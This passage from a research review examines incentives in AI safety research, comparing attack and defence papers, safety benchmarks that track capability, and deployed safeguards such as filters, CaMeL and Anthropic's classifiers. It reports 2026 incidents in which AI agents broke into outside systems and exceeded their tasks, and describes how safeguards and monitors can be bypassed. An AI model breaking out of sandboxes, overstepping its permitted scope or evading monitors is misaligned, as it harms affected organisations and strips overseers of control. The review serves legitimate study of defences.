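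If the conferences publish little theory, the terms of safety grants can explain only part of that. Most authors also have to satisfy a university or company, ordinary science funders and the conference's own reviewers. The search understates the role of specialist funders because it used a fixed list of names and did not cover the full text of every acknowledgement. Acknowledgements also don't show whether a funder influenced the choice of topic.

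Fellowships contribute to enough published papers that their length and expected output matter. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, led 48 papers, slightly more than Google DeepMind's 42. However, Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers, and its staff often mentor outside projects.

### Little research on products in use

Researchers could find plenty of visible problems in AI products already on the market. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked for research on these problems in 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Strauss and colleagues divided credit for joint papers, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted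 as half a paper for OpenAI.

A keyword search for high-risk areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright, matched 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers. Six company papers and 16 university papers dealt with behavioural topics such as sycophancy and persuasion, and none covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots. Only four papers in the collection addressed moderation and filtering, although security companies have paid hundreds of millions of dollars for businesses that sell such filters.

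These percentages are shares of all generative-AI papers, and safety and reliability research as a whole made up only 16 percent of company papers and 12 percent of university papers. Keyword searches also miss some papers. The medical search looked for words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could have missed a study of bad advice to patients at home.

Strauss and colleagues blame two influences. One is commercial, because a company that publishes evidence of harm from its own product gives that evidence to regulators and to people who might sue. Outside researchers cannot easily fill the gap, because the company holds the records of how people use the product. The other is concern about existential risk, which directs attention to the model itself and to future dangers. The counts cannot distinguish the effects of these influences or show what companies study in private.

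Still, the commercial explanation implies a limit to the usual argument about legibility, because a failure can be so visible and so expensive to admit that a company prefers not to publish about it. The finding is evidence against the view that researchers chase whatever is near and obvious. It is not evidence that companies prefer theory, because most of their safety papers were about testing before release and model alignment, which includes RLHF and similar methods that improve current products.

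Companies may also influence what academics study. The companies' generative-AI papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. An academic who needs citations has some reason to work on the same questions as the companies, although famous models and large budgets probably explain part of the citation gap.

Conference papers are similarly removed from products in use. In Silva's data, 94 percent of safety papers relied on automated metrics, about 1 percent studied people, and 0.8 percent drew on deployed systems. Only 11 percent of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics abstracts. Silva is mainly concerned with racial harm, and found that eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race and none named Black communities. These low figures partly result from Silva's definitions, which class most work on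 social bias as ethics, as the paper acknowledges. But some of the research classed as ethics is about mitigations, and it found that toxicity filters and alignment training can disadvantage speakers of African American English.

People who build such mitigations may rarely work with those who study their side effects. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship and found that more than 80 percent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics.

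The conferences also publish little on the gravest risks. Silva found 28 papers in total on controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous abilities, and biological risk. The July count, which extends into 2026, includes 101. Much of this work is practical and near-term, and a test for a dangerous ability can affect a release decision within weeks. The distinction between mitigation and foundational work therefore poorly predicts what appears at conferences. A better predictor seems to be whether a researcher can run the experiment on an available model and report a score.

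### What three companies published up to 2024

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) categorized 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were on improving human feedback, 19 on interpretability, ten on robustness and nine on safety evaluations. Two were on safety by design, a category in which they include agent foundations and AI with formal proofs of safety.

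Here too, the foundational share varies widely depending on which categories count as foundational. Safety by design alone makes up 2.5 percent, and adding interpretability raises the share to 26 percent. The human-feedback category combines RLHF with more speculative ideas such as debate, a form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Including the whole category would raise the share to 65 percent, which is clearly too high, but the category totals don't show how much of it is foundational.

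Delaney and colleagues also considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it meet regulations, or make its products more useful. Safety by design did poorly on all three. The public pays little attention to long-term bets, regulators can't require a breakthrough, and the research doesn't help current products as long as existing methods keep improving them. Among human feedback methods, they expected companies to favour RLHF over debate "because pay-offs will be quicker and more likely".

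Interpretability fits this account less well. Customers rarely notice it, yet it made up almost a quarter of the papers. Delaney and colleagues suggest that it helps a company hire technical staff and might eventually lead to better models. They also note that Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, so the total may reflect one company's history and values more than a general commercial incentive.

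They reasoned about these incentives without observing managers' decisions, and they saw only what the companies published. Companies may do more robustness work than they publish, because publishing a defence can help attackers get around it. The small number of theory papers may partly reflect researchers' own doubts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for years a leading advocate of agent foundations, had moved away from the subject because it no longer expected significant results in time.

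### Attack papers and defence papers

Academic publishing may reward finding faults more than fixing them. Zhang (2026) argues this in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, using the reference lists of 16 reviews of AI security. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 papers whose main contribution was an attack and 518 whose main contribution was a defence, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In a second group of surveys, the average ratio was 2.15 to 1.

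Both figures depend heavily on which reviews they include. Counting duplicates, the 16 reviews cite 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, or 1.40 to 1. One review, on attacks that need no access to a model's internals, cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers. Without it, the ratio falls to 1.10. Another, on certified robustness, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers, and the ratio rises to 1.92 if only that review is left out. The 2.15 figure is an average of the surveys' ratios, which gives extra weight to lopsided surveys. Together, the 15 surveys used for that figure cite 627 attack papers and 374 defence papers, or 1.68 to 1.

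The differences between conferences are more striking:

| Conference | Field | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | Security | 3.00 |
| CVPR | Computer vision | 4.64 |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 0.95 |
| ICML | Machine learning | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 0.82 |

The imbalance is therefore mainly a feature of security and computer-vision conferences. At the three conferences in the July count, defences are slightly ahead.

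Zhang gives several reasons why an attack is easier to publish than a defence. A researcher reporting an attack needs to show only that some system fails under some conditions, and every newly released model is another target. A defence has to hold up against many attacks, including ones that adapt to it, without making the model much slower or less useful. Zhang's example is federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model by sending in updates instead of their private data. Some attacks reconstruct the data from the updates. They work best when an update comes from a single example, and a paper can report success in that easy case even though a defence has to work in realistic ones.

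A later attack can overturn a defence paper's main claim, whereas people may still value an old attack for what it revealed about how models work. Testing an attack can also take few resources, while putting a defence into practice may require new hardware or changes throughout a product.

Zhang considers the objection that a young field should find its weaknesses before it tries to fix them. The objection is persuasive for new technologies such as AI agents, but less so for older problems, and in Zhang's data the gap widened as the field grew between 2017 and 2022. The gap appears to narrow after that, probably because recent papers take time to reach a review.

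A stronger objection is that usable defences are scarcer than papers about them. Organisations may ignore a published defence because it slows their systems or needs new equipment, and another paper would not help. Companies may also run defences they never describe in public. Zhang accepts that the objection holds in some areas and broadens the proposal to include engineering, maintenance and ways for companies to share what they learn. But Zhang argues that public research on defence is still necessary because outsiders cannot check or build on private defences.

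Attack papers complicate the larger argument about incentives because they are neither near-term mitigation nor foundational research. An attack paper is quick to produce and its results are easy to understand, but it makes nobody safer until somebody acts on it. If security conferences do favour such papers, they disadvantage both filters and secure designs. Academics have also produced a large body of foundational defence work, as the certified-robustness review shows. These methods provide mathematical guarantees that small changes to an input cannot change a model's answer, but the guarantees often don't carry over to larger or more realistic systems.

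### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A safety score can also improve without any safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens. The title means presenting ordinary gains in a model's ability as progress on safety.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on a set of benchmarks for knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the scores on a common scale in a table $B$, with one row for each model, and then found the single weighted combination of benchmarks, $PC_1$, along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. Each model's capability score was its position along it:

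$$\text{capability score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
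| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in scalable oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
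| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks rose closely with model capability. A developer could raise those scores by training a larger model and then report the gain as safety progress. But the more capable models scored worse on the benchmarks for weapons knowledge and sycophancy.

Sometimes the formula for the score causes the problem. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure, the Brier score, is lower for better models, and for the confidence $c$ that a model gives its answer, it splits into two parts:

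$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_c - c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big]$$

Here $p_c$ is how often the model is right when its confidence is $c$. The first part measures calibration, but the second mostly measures accuracy. A model that always states 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A model that always states 95 percent and is right 90 percent of the time is overconfident, yet it gets a lower, better score of 0.0925. Across language models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 0.96, while that of a measure based only on the first part was 0.20.

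Ren and colleagues suggest that safetywashing arises in three ways: people assume that anything from a famous safety team is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe ordinary work as safety to win grants. They do not measure how common each is. The correlations show that safetywashing is possible, but provide little evidence of how often it happens or is deliberate.

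The cutoff for a low correlation with capability is also uncertain. Ren and colleagues set it at 0.40, but with 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. A benchmark whose scores rise with capability can still measure something that makes people safer, such as truthfulness. Ren and colleagues argue that researchers should spend less effort on the problems these benchmarks measure, since larger models will probably solve them anyway, and more on problems that will persist or get worse.

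That advice does not favour mitigation or foundational work as a whole. Resistance to jailbreaks, a typical target for mitigation, passes their test, while two benchmarks for scalable oversight fail it. The second result is weaker evidence about scalable oversight itself, because researchers there want to know whether a weaker supervisor can get correct answers out of a stronger model, and the stronger model's own score does not measure that.

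Silva cites the study as the reason for counting general reliability research separately from safety research. A definition of safety that included reliability research would increase the safety total and probably reduce the foundational share.

Ren and colleagues go further and call alignment theory a counterproductive guide to choosing research, because its verbal arguments failed to predict which benchmark scores would rise with capability. This is a fair criticism of using such arguments to choose benchmarks, but it does not apply to a mathematical result like Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's, which does not predict benchmark scores.

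## Which safeguards companies install

Companies protect advanced AI models mainly with mitigation, usually several layers of safety training, filters and monitoring. A secure design called CaMeL stops nearly all prompt injection in published tests, but agents that use it complete fewer tasks and need more computing power. Extra computing also limited the use of Anthropic's main filter until the company's engineers cut it from about 24 percent to about 1 percent. After AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, developers paused some work and gave outside assessors more access.

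### The layers around a model

In their February 2026 review, Bengio and colleagues describe the safeguards that developers and their customers can use, along with the weaknesses of each. These are the main ones for a finished product:

| Safeguard | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Trains the model on attacks so that it learns to handle them | Attackers keep finding new ones |
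| Input and output filters | Block harmful requests and answers | Need extra computing, and some attacks get through |
| Usage monitoring | Finds malicious users so that the developer can cut them off | Misses some misuse and can hinder safety research |
| Reasoning monitors | Look for harmful plans in the text a model writes before it answers | The text can be misleading |
| Sandboxing | Stops an agent from acting on the outside world | Rules out tasks that need outside access |
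| Human approval | Has a person check important decisions | People trust the system too much or cannot keep up |

Developers use adversarial training on almost all leading models, according to Bengio and colleagues, but they have made little use of interpretability or mathematical verification in products. They increasingly combine several safeguards because none is reliable alone. If each of three layers misses a tenth of attacks, and they fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. Many more get through if the layers share a weakness, as two filters trained on the same examples may.

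Developers also limit access. A company can offer a model only through its own app, let programmers connect to it, let customers fine-tune it, or publish its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Each option in turn gives users more freedom and the developer less control. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall the model, and users can remove its safeguards.

A company that builds on someone else's model usually cannot retrain it, so it has to rely on the developer's safety training and add protection outside the model. The start-ups that security companies have bought since 2024 mostly sell this kind of protection. The company's other option is to restructure the agent itself, which takes more work.

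Models have become harder to attack through prompt injection. Bengio and colleagues report that, among major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, the share of attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell over time but remained relatively high. These figures come from developers, who differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, so the figures are a poor guide to how well products resist attack in everyday use.

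### How a filter decides what to block

Whoever runs a guardrail classifier chooses the score at which it blocks text. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text.

False alarms are a problem even for an accurate filter, because attacks are rare. Suppose an agent reads a million emails, of which 100 contain an attack, and the filter catches 95 percent of attacks while wrongly flagging 0.5 percent of harmless emails. It stops 95 attacks but blocks about 5,000 harmless emails, so fewer than 2 percent of the blocked emails contain an attack. Each false alarm may remove something the agent needed for its task.

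Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) describe this kind of protection in *A2AS* as easy to install but easy to bypass with new techniques. They add that the extra model slows the system down and becomes less effective unless someone keeps updating it. Testers have defeated many published filters by adapting their methods to each one.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a way of building agents. It extends the pattern in which one model plans without reading untrusted text and another reads that text but has no tools. The Schneier on Security blog post *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as an apparently important advance.

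Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the budget to the colleague named in yesterday's meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. The planning model reads only the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that opens the notes, finds the colleague's address and emails the budget there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
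3. When the program needs the address, the second model reads the notes and extracts it.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. The address came from the notes, for example, and only finance staff may read the budget.
5. Before the email goes out, a rule written for the email tool checks these labels and either allows or refuses the call.

Because the plan is fixed in advance, nothing in the notes can add a step, but someone who edited them could still supply a wrong address. The labels close this gap, because the rule blocks sending the budget if the address belongs to someone outside the finance team. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that builds on the design, describes the labels as protection for the data in a tool call that the planner chose correctly.

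The guarantee covers which actions the agent takes and where data may go, but the second model can still write a false summary. The guarantee also applies to only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that a team of agents can be insecure even if each agent runs CaMeL. Their extended version of CaMeL keeps trusted instructions and untrusted data apart when one agent passes work to another. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0 percent with the extension.

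### What CaMeL costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, messaging, banking and travel tasks, which researchers run with and without planted instructions. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared several defences using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
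|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Classifier that detects injections | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0.0% |

With CaMeL, the agent completed about a third fewer ordinary tasks than it did without protection. This comparison is approximate because Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results and used its published figures instead. Under attack, the agent completed slightly more tasks with CaMeL than without it, so how much a company loses by using CaMeL depends on how often it expects attacks.

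The detector did worse than CaMeL on all three measures, so a company that chose it because it was easy to install would have been less secure and completed fewer tasks. The sanitizer, which Bhagwatkar and colleagues built, is a language model that rewrites whatever a tool returns to remove anything suspicious before the agent reads it. It is still mitigation, since it has to recognise each attack, but it matched CaMeL's security on this benchmark and completed many more tasks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues warn against relying on this result because they consider the benchmark's attacks too weak. The sanitizer's score of zero therefore doesn't show whether it would hold up as well as CaMeL against a determined attacker.

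Smaller models have more trouble with CaMeL. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested it on 15 open-weight models, most of them small enough to run on modest hardware. CaMeL reduced the average share of ordinary tasks completed from 59.4 to 24.9 percent. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, compared with 2,322 against the unprotected agents. Many of the lost tasks failed for reasons unrelated to security rules. The planning model has to write a program that runs, and one model failed to do so in 68 percent of cases.

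Failed programs also cost money, because the system has the model repair them, up to ten times. Xu and colleagues measured about 94,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process and providers charge for) per task with CaMeL, against 28,000 without protection. Since CaMeL also completed fewer tasks, it used about six times as many tokens per completed task under attack.

*SecureClaw* (2026) includes another full run of the benchmark, in which CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. That paper, Xu and colleagues, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues all propose rival defences, so none of these researchers had much reason to tune CaMeL for the best result. Others view the design more favourably. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the loss comparatively modest, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes task performance as comparable. "Comparable"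 is hard to reconcile with a drop from 83 to 54 percent, but results vary a lot with the model. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67 percent.

Whether the loss persists depends largely on how well future models write programs. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested their extension with five models and found that stronger ones lost less. Xu and colleagues saw a similar improvement in one family of models, where the share of tasks without a working program fell from 22.9 to 3.3 percent as model size increased. Across all 15 models they tested, however, the failure rate did not fall reliably with ability. Most of those models are far weaker than the ones frontier developers sell, so the results apply more to agents on phones and laptops than to the best commercial agents.

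Better programming will not remove every difficulty. When an agent operates a computer through its screen, its planner has to prepare for whatever might appear there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents. The average plan grew from 52 lines of code with about four branches to 213 lines with about 40, and roughly half of each plan was fallback code that never ran. The protected agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of frontier models. CaMeL's rules for individual tools did not help, because the same click might log a user in or delete a file.

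### Why a company might still choose a filter

CaMeL also takes engineering work to install. It needs its own interpreter and a rule for every tool, and Tallam and Miller point out that a large organisation may have hundreds of tools. They work for a security vendor, and in mid-2025 they described CaMeL as an academic prototype that needed more development before enterprises could depend on it. Neelou and colleagues, who include employees of Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Cisco, consider the restructuring impractical for many uses, although they are promoting their own framework. Foerster and colleagues and Peters-Gill and colleagues both include researchers from the company AI Sequrity, which suggests some commercial interest in the design but doesn't show that customers run it.

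An illustrative calculation shows how a decent filter weakens the case for a redesign. Suppose each completed task is worth £1 to a company, one task in a thousand comes under attack, and the GPT-4o figures apply. Over a thousand tasks, switching from no defence to CaMeL loses £294 worth of work and prevents 0.577 successful attacks on average. The switch pays if a successful attack costs the company more than

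$$\frac{294}{0.577} \approx £510$$

Now suppose the company already uses the sanitizer, and that real attackers get past it 5 percent of the time. Moving to CaMeL loses £205 of work and prevents only 0.05 successful attacks, so the threshold rises to £4,100. The calculation leaves out engineering and computing costs, which would raise both thresholds.

A bank whose agent can transfer money might easily exceed £4,100, while a company whose agent sorts job applications might not. If most of the harm falls on the applicants, the second company may keep the filter even when the redesign would be better for everyone together. So a company may choose a filter without being short-sighted or preferring visible work.

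With secure design, an agent may need a person's approval less often because software already blocks it from taking certain actions. Task completion rates don't measure this advantage. As companies give agents longer jobs to do without supervision, it could become worth more to them than the tasks their agents can no longer complete.

### How Anthropic made its filter cheaper

Cost can matter a lot for mitigation too, as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers show. These are filters meant to catch attempts to get dangerous information from its Claude models, especially information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what is allowed. For example, Claude may help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. A language model then produces examples of allowed and forbidden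 conversations, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first prototype withstood thousands of hours of testing but refused many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing. The company then built a lighter version. According to the paper, this version cut the success rate of attacks from 86 to 4.4 percent, refused an additional 0.38 percent of 5,000 real conversations, and added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model.

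Those costs still limited how practical the system was to deploy, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, acknowledge. All of them work at Anthropic, and they describe three successive redesigns:

| System | Computing relative to the older filter | Live traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older filter | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
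| One filter that reads requests and answers together | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two stages: a small filter, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Two stages: a probe, then a filter | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The largest saving comes from the probe. As a model writes, it produces long lists of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by a set of learned weights $W$, adds a constant $b$, and uses the function $\sigma$ to turn the result into a probability that the conversation is harmful:

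$$p = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi + b)$$

Here $\psi$ stands for the activations, which the model has already calculated to write its answer, so the probe adds very little computation. For one open model that Cunningham and colleagues use as an example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate filter needs about 8 billion. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5 percent of it to a filter that needs more computation, and the system then combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the errors of the probe and a filter are more independent than those of two filters, so the probe and a filter work better together.

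Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the new system's overhead as roughly 1 percent, which is consistent with the table, since 3.5 percent of 23.7 percent is about 0.8 percent. A developer that spends $10 billion a year running its models would save more than $2 billion of that by switching from the older filter to the new one.

The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, but the first figure is only 19 of the 5,000 conversations. In the like-for-like comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073 to 0.050 percent. The 0.05 percent comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking it. It includes every flagged request, some of which may have been harmful.

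If the figures in the last two rows of the table are comparable, the final system refuses about 40 percent more requests than the two-stage filter without a probe, but needs only an eighth of the computing. It also appeared to be more secure. Anthropic's choice of this system suggests that the engineers valued less computing and better security over fewer refusals.

The security result rests on few observations. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older filter over 695,000 queries, and one in the final system over 198,000. If the final system were as weak as the older filter, testers would still have found at most one weakness in it about 12 percent of the time. The trend across all three redesigns makes a real improvement likely, but its size is uncertain. Anthropic says the probes build on its interpretability research. Some foundational work has therefore reached a product by reducing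 the computation a mitigation needs, although a probe only detects a pattern in the activations and doesn't explain how the model works.

### After the 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Other developers then admitted similar incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions one in which agents hacked an Australian government website. California later sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. ITPro also links incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations by Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI systems. If so, some agents reached the outside world because people set up the test environment wrongly. Sandboxing is one of the strongest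 safeguards on Bengio and colleagues' list, but it can fail when the sandbox is misconfigured.

OpenAI paused deployment-oriented training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies also extended their monitoring and reassigned some staff. ITPro reported that OpenAI later decided not to release its next Astra model because the agent had gone beyond the scope of its tasks. Withholding a flagship product costs revenue, so the incidents affected OpenAI's business decisions as well as its public statements.

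OpenAI then signed agreements with four outside assessors. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's existing safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, the interpretability start-up, will analyse models during training.

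The assessors can see far more than outside researchers usually do. Depending on the work, OpenAI may give them unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and let them talk to the engineers responsible. This access could reduce one of the main obstacles to independent research on AI products, which is that companies hold most of the evidence. The assessors' independence varies. Goodfire will publish what it finds, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to a specialist contractor than an auditor.

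OpenAI says the assessments "also support" its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. ITPro, which quotes this statement, goes further and writes that the company admits political pressure forced it to act. The incidents, the lawsuit and the accord came within months of each other, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

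Most of these responses are mitigation or evaluation. Monitoring can catch a misbehaving agent, and a pause keeps it from doing harm for a few weeks, but neither changes how the agent works. A secure-by-design response would be a training environment that an agent could not leave even if someone misconfigured part of it. The companies may have built such environments without describing them publicly. Of the four agreements, Goodfire's is the closest to foundational research, and its work might explain why training produced agents that behaved this way. However, that work also includes debugging current models. An explanation would help only if OpenAI changed its training in response.

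### Safety promises and new laws

A few months before these incidents, Anthropic weakened the main promise to pause in its safety framework, a document that sets out how a developer will manage risks as its models improve. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Anthropic's had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic removed that pledge, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

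Six months later Anthropic did pause some of its work. The two decisions are compatible, because the August pause was short and covered particular activities, whereas the old pledge could have stopped development of a whole model. The competitive risk was also different, because a company that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI was pausing work too. Anthropic was also now responding to break-ins that had already happened rather than to a possible future risk. This fits the idea that companies respond more to visible failures than to forecasts, though two decisions by one company cannot establish it.

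Developers sometimes act before anyone has been harmed. In 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues. The worrying test results gave managers a specific reason to act. Here too, companies could add the safeguards to existing models without delaying a release for years.

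Customers probably push companies in the same direction. They notice when a product refuses a harmless request or becomes slower and more expensive, which are the faults Anthropic's engineers worked to remove. Business customers may also ask what protects their data, but it is easier for them to check whether a feature list includes a filter than to judge an agent's architecture.

New laws mostly require companies to disclose information and follow certain procedures. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers documentation and, for the most advanced models, evaluations, risk mitigation, information security and incident reports. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to assess how such rules would affect safety. A developer can meet many of these duties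 with filters, tests and good records. California's lawsuit could have a different effect. If a court made OpenAI pay for damage its agents caused, the company would gain more from any safeguard that worked, including a redesign.

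## How four long-run methods reached use or stalled

RLHF, differential privacy and memory-safe programming languages all began as research whose benefits were years away, and are now used in widely adopted products. CHERI, a redesign of computer processors that would block a common kind of attack, has received roughly £300 million from the British government and industry, but no product built on it was on the market in July 2025. All four received research funding. They differed more in how much an adopter had to change and whether one organisation could make the change alone.

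### Learning from human preferences

Paul Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method behind RLHF in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). It suits tasks for which people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write down a rule that defines it. A person compares two short recordings of a system at work and picks the better one. A separate model, called a reward model, learns to predict such choices. In the version that *B-Pref* (2021) describes, the predicted probability that a person prefers recording 1 to recording 0 is

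$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_0}+e^{R_1}}$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_0$ are the total rewards that the reward model gives the two recordings. If the totals differ by 1, the model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring recording 73 percent of the time. If they differ by 2, it predicts 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made. The system then learns to behave in ways that earn a high predicted reward. People took about five hours to make 5,000 comparisons, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage.

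Five years later, OpenAI used the method on its language model GPT-3, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes. GPT-3 had learned to continue a piece of text, not to do what a user asks. OpenAI collected prompts, some from users of its service, paid people to compare different answers to each one, and trained the model on their choices. The resulting model, InstructGPT, had the same architecture as GPT-3 but followed explicit instructions more reliably. The people judging the answers preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Later that year, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way.

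OpenAI presented its RLHF work as a way to prevent unintended behaviour in models that hundreds of applications relied on. But users also preferred the answers, which could come from a model less than a hundredth of the size and much cheaper to run. Even a competitor that cared nothing about safety had good reason to copy the method. Because RLHF improved both safety and product quality, we can't tell from its spread which mattered more. A better test would be a method that makes a product safer but less useful, such as CaMeL, the agent design that blocks prompt injection but completes fewer tasks. There is little sign so far that companies use it.

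OpenAI and DeepMind also published their research, so competitors could use it for free. Both labs did the research anyway, presumably because they expected their own gain to cover the cost.

### Differential privacy at companies and the Census Bureau

A statistical agency wants to publish useful totals without revealing anybody's answers. In 2006 Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, gave an exact definition of success, now called differential privacy. Two of the four worked at Microsoft and the others at Israeli research institutions, one of them on a postdoctoral fellowship. Their condition is

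$$\left|\ln\frac{\Pr[T(x)=t]}{\Pr[T(x')=t]}\right|\le\varepsilon$$

If two databases $x$ and $x'$ differ in only one person's entry, every possible published result $t$ must be almost equally likely from either, and $\varepsilon$ limits how far apart the two probabilities can be.

An agency can meet the condition for a simple count by adding random noise with an average size of $1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, changing one person's answer alters the probability of any result by at most about 11 percent, and the published count is wrong by 10 on average. That error hardly matters in a city of 100,000, but it would ruin a count of 20 people in a village. Much of the later dispute was about small places and groups.

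Differential privacy was adopted quickly in new products. *Issues Encountered Deploying Differential Privacy* (Garfinkel, Abowd and Powazek, 2018) dates the first working system to 2008, when the US Census Bureau used the method in OnTheMap, which shows commuting patterns. Google followed six years later in its Chrome browser, and then Apple and Microsoft. Their software adds noise to the data on the user's own device, so the company cannot reliably infer anything about one person. According to Garfinkel and colleagues, the companies did this to make the public more willing to accept data collection, so they had a commercial reason to adopt the method. *Challenges and Opportunities for Differential Privacy in the U.S. Federal Government* (2024) notes that they also kept to narrow tasks and had specialists oversee them.

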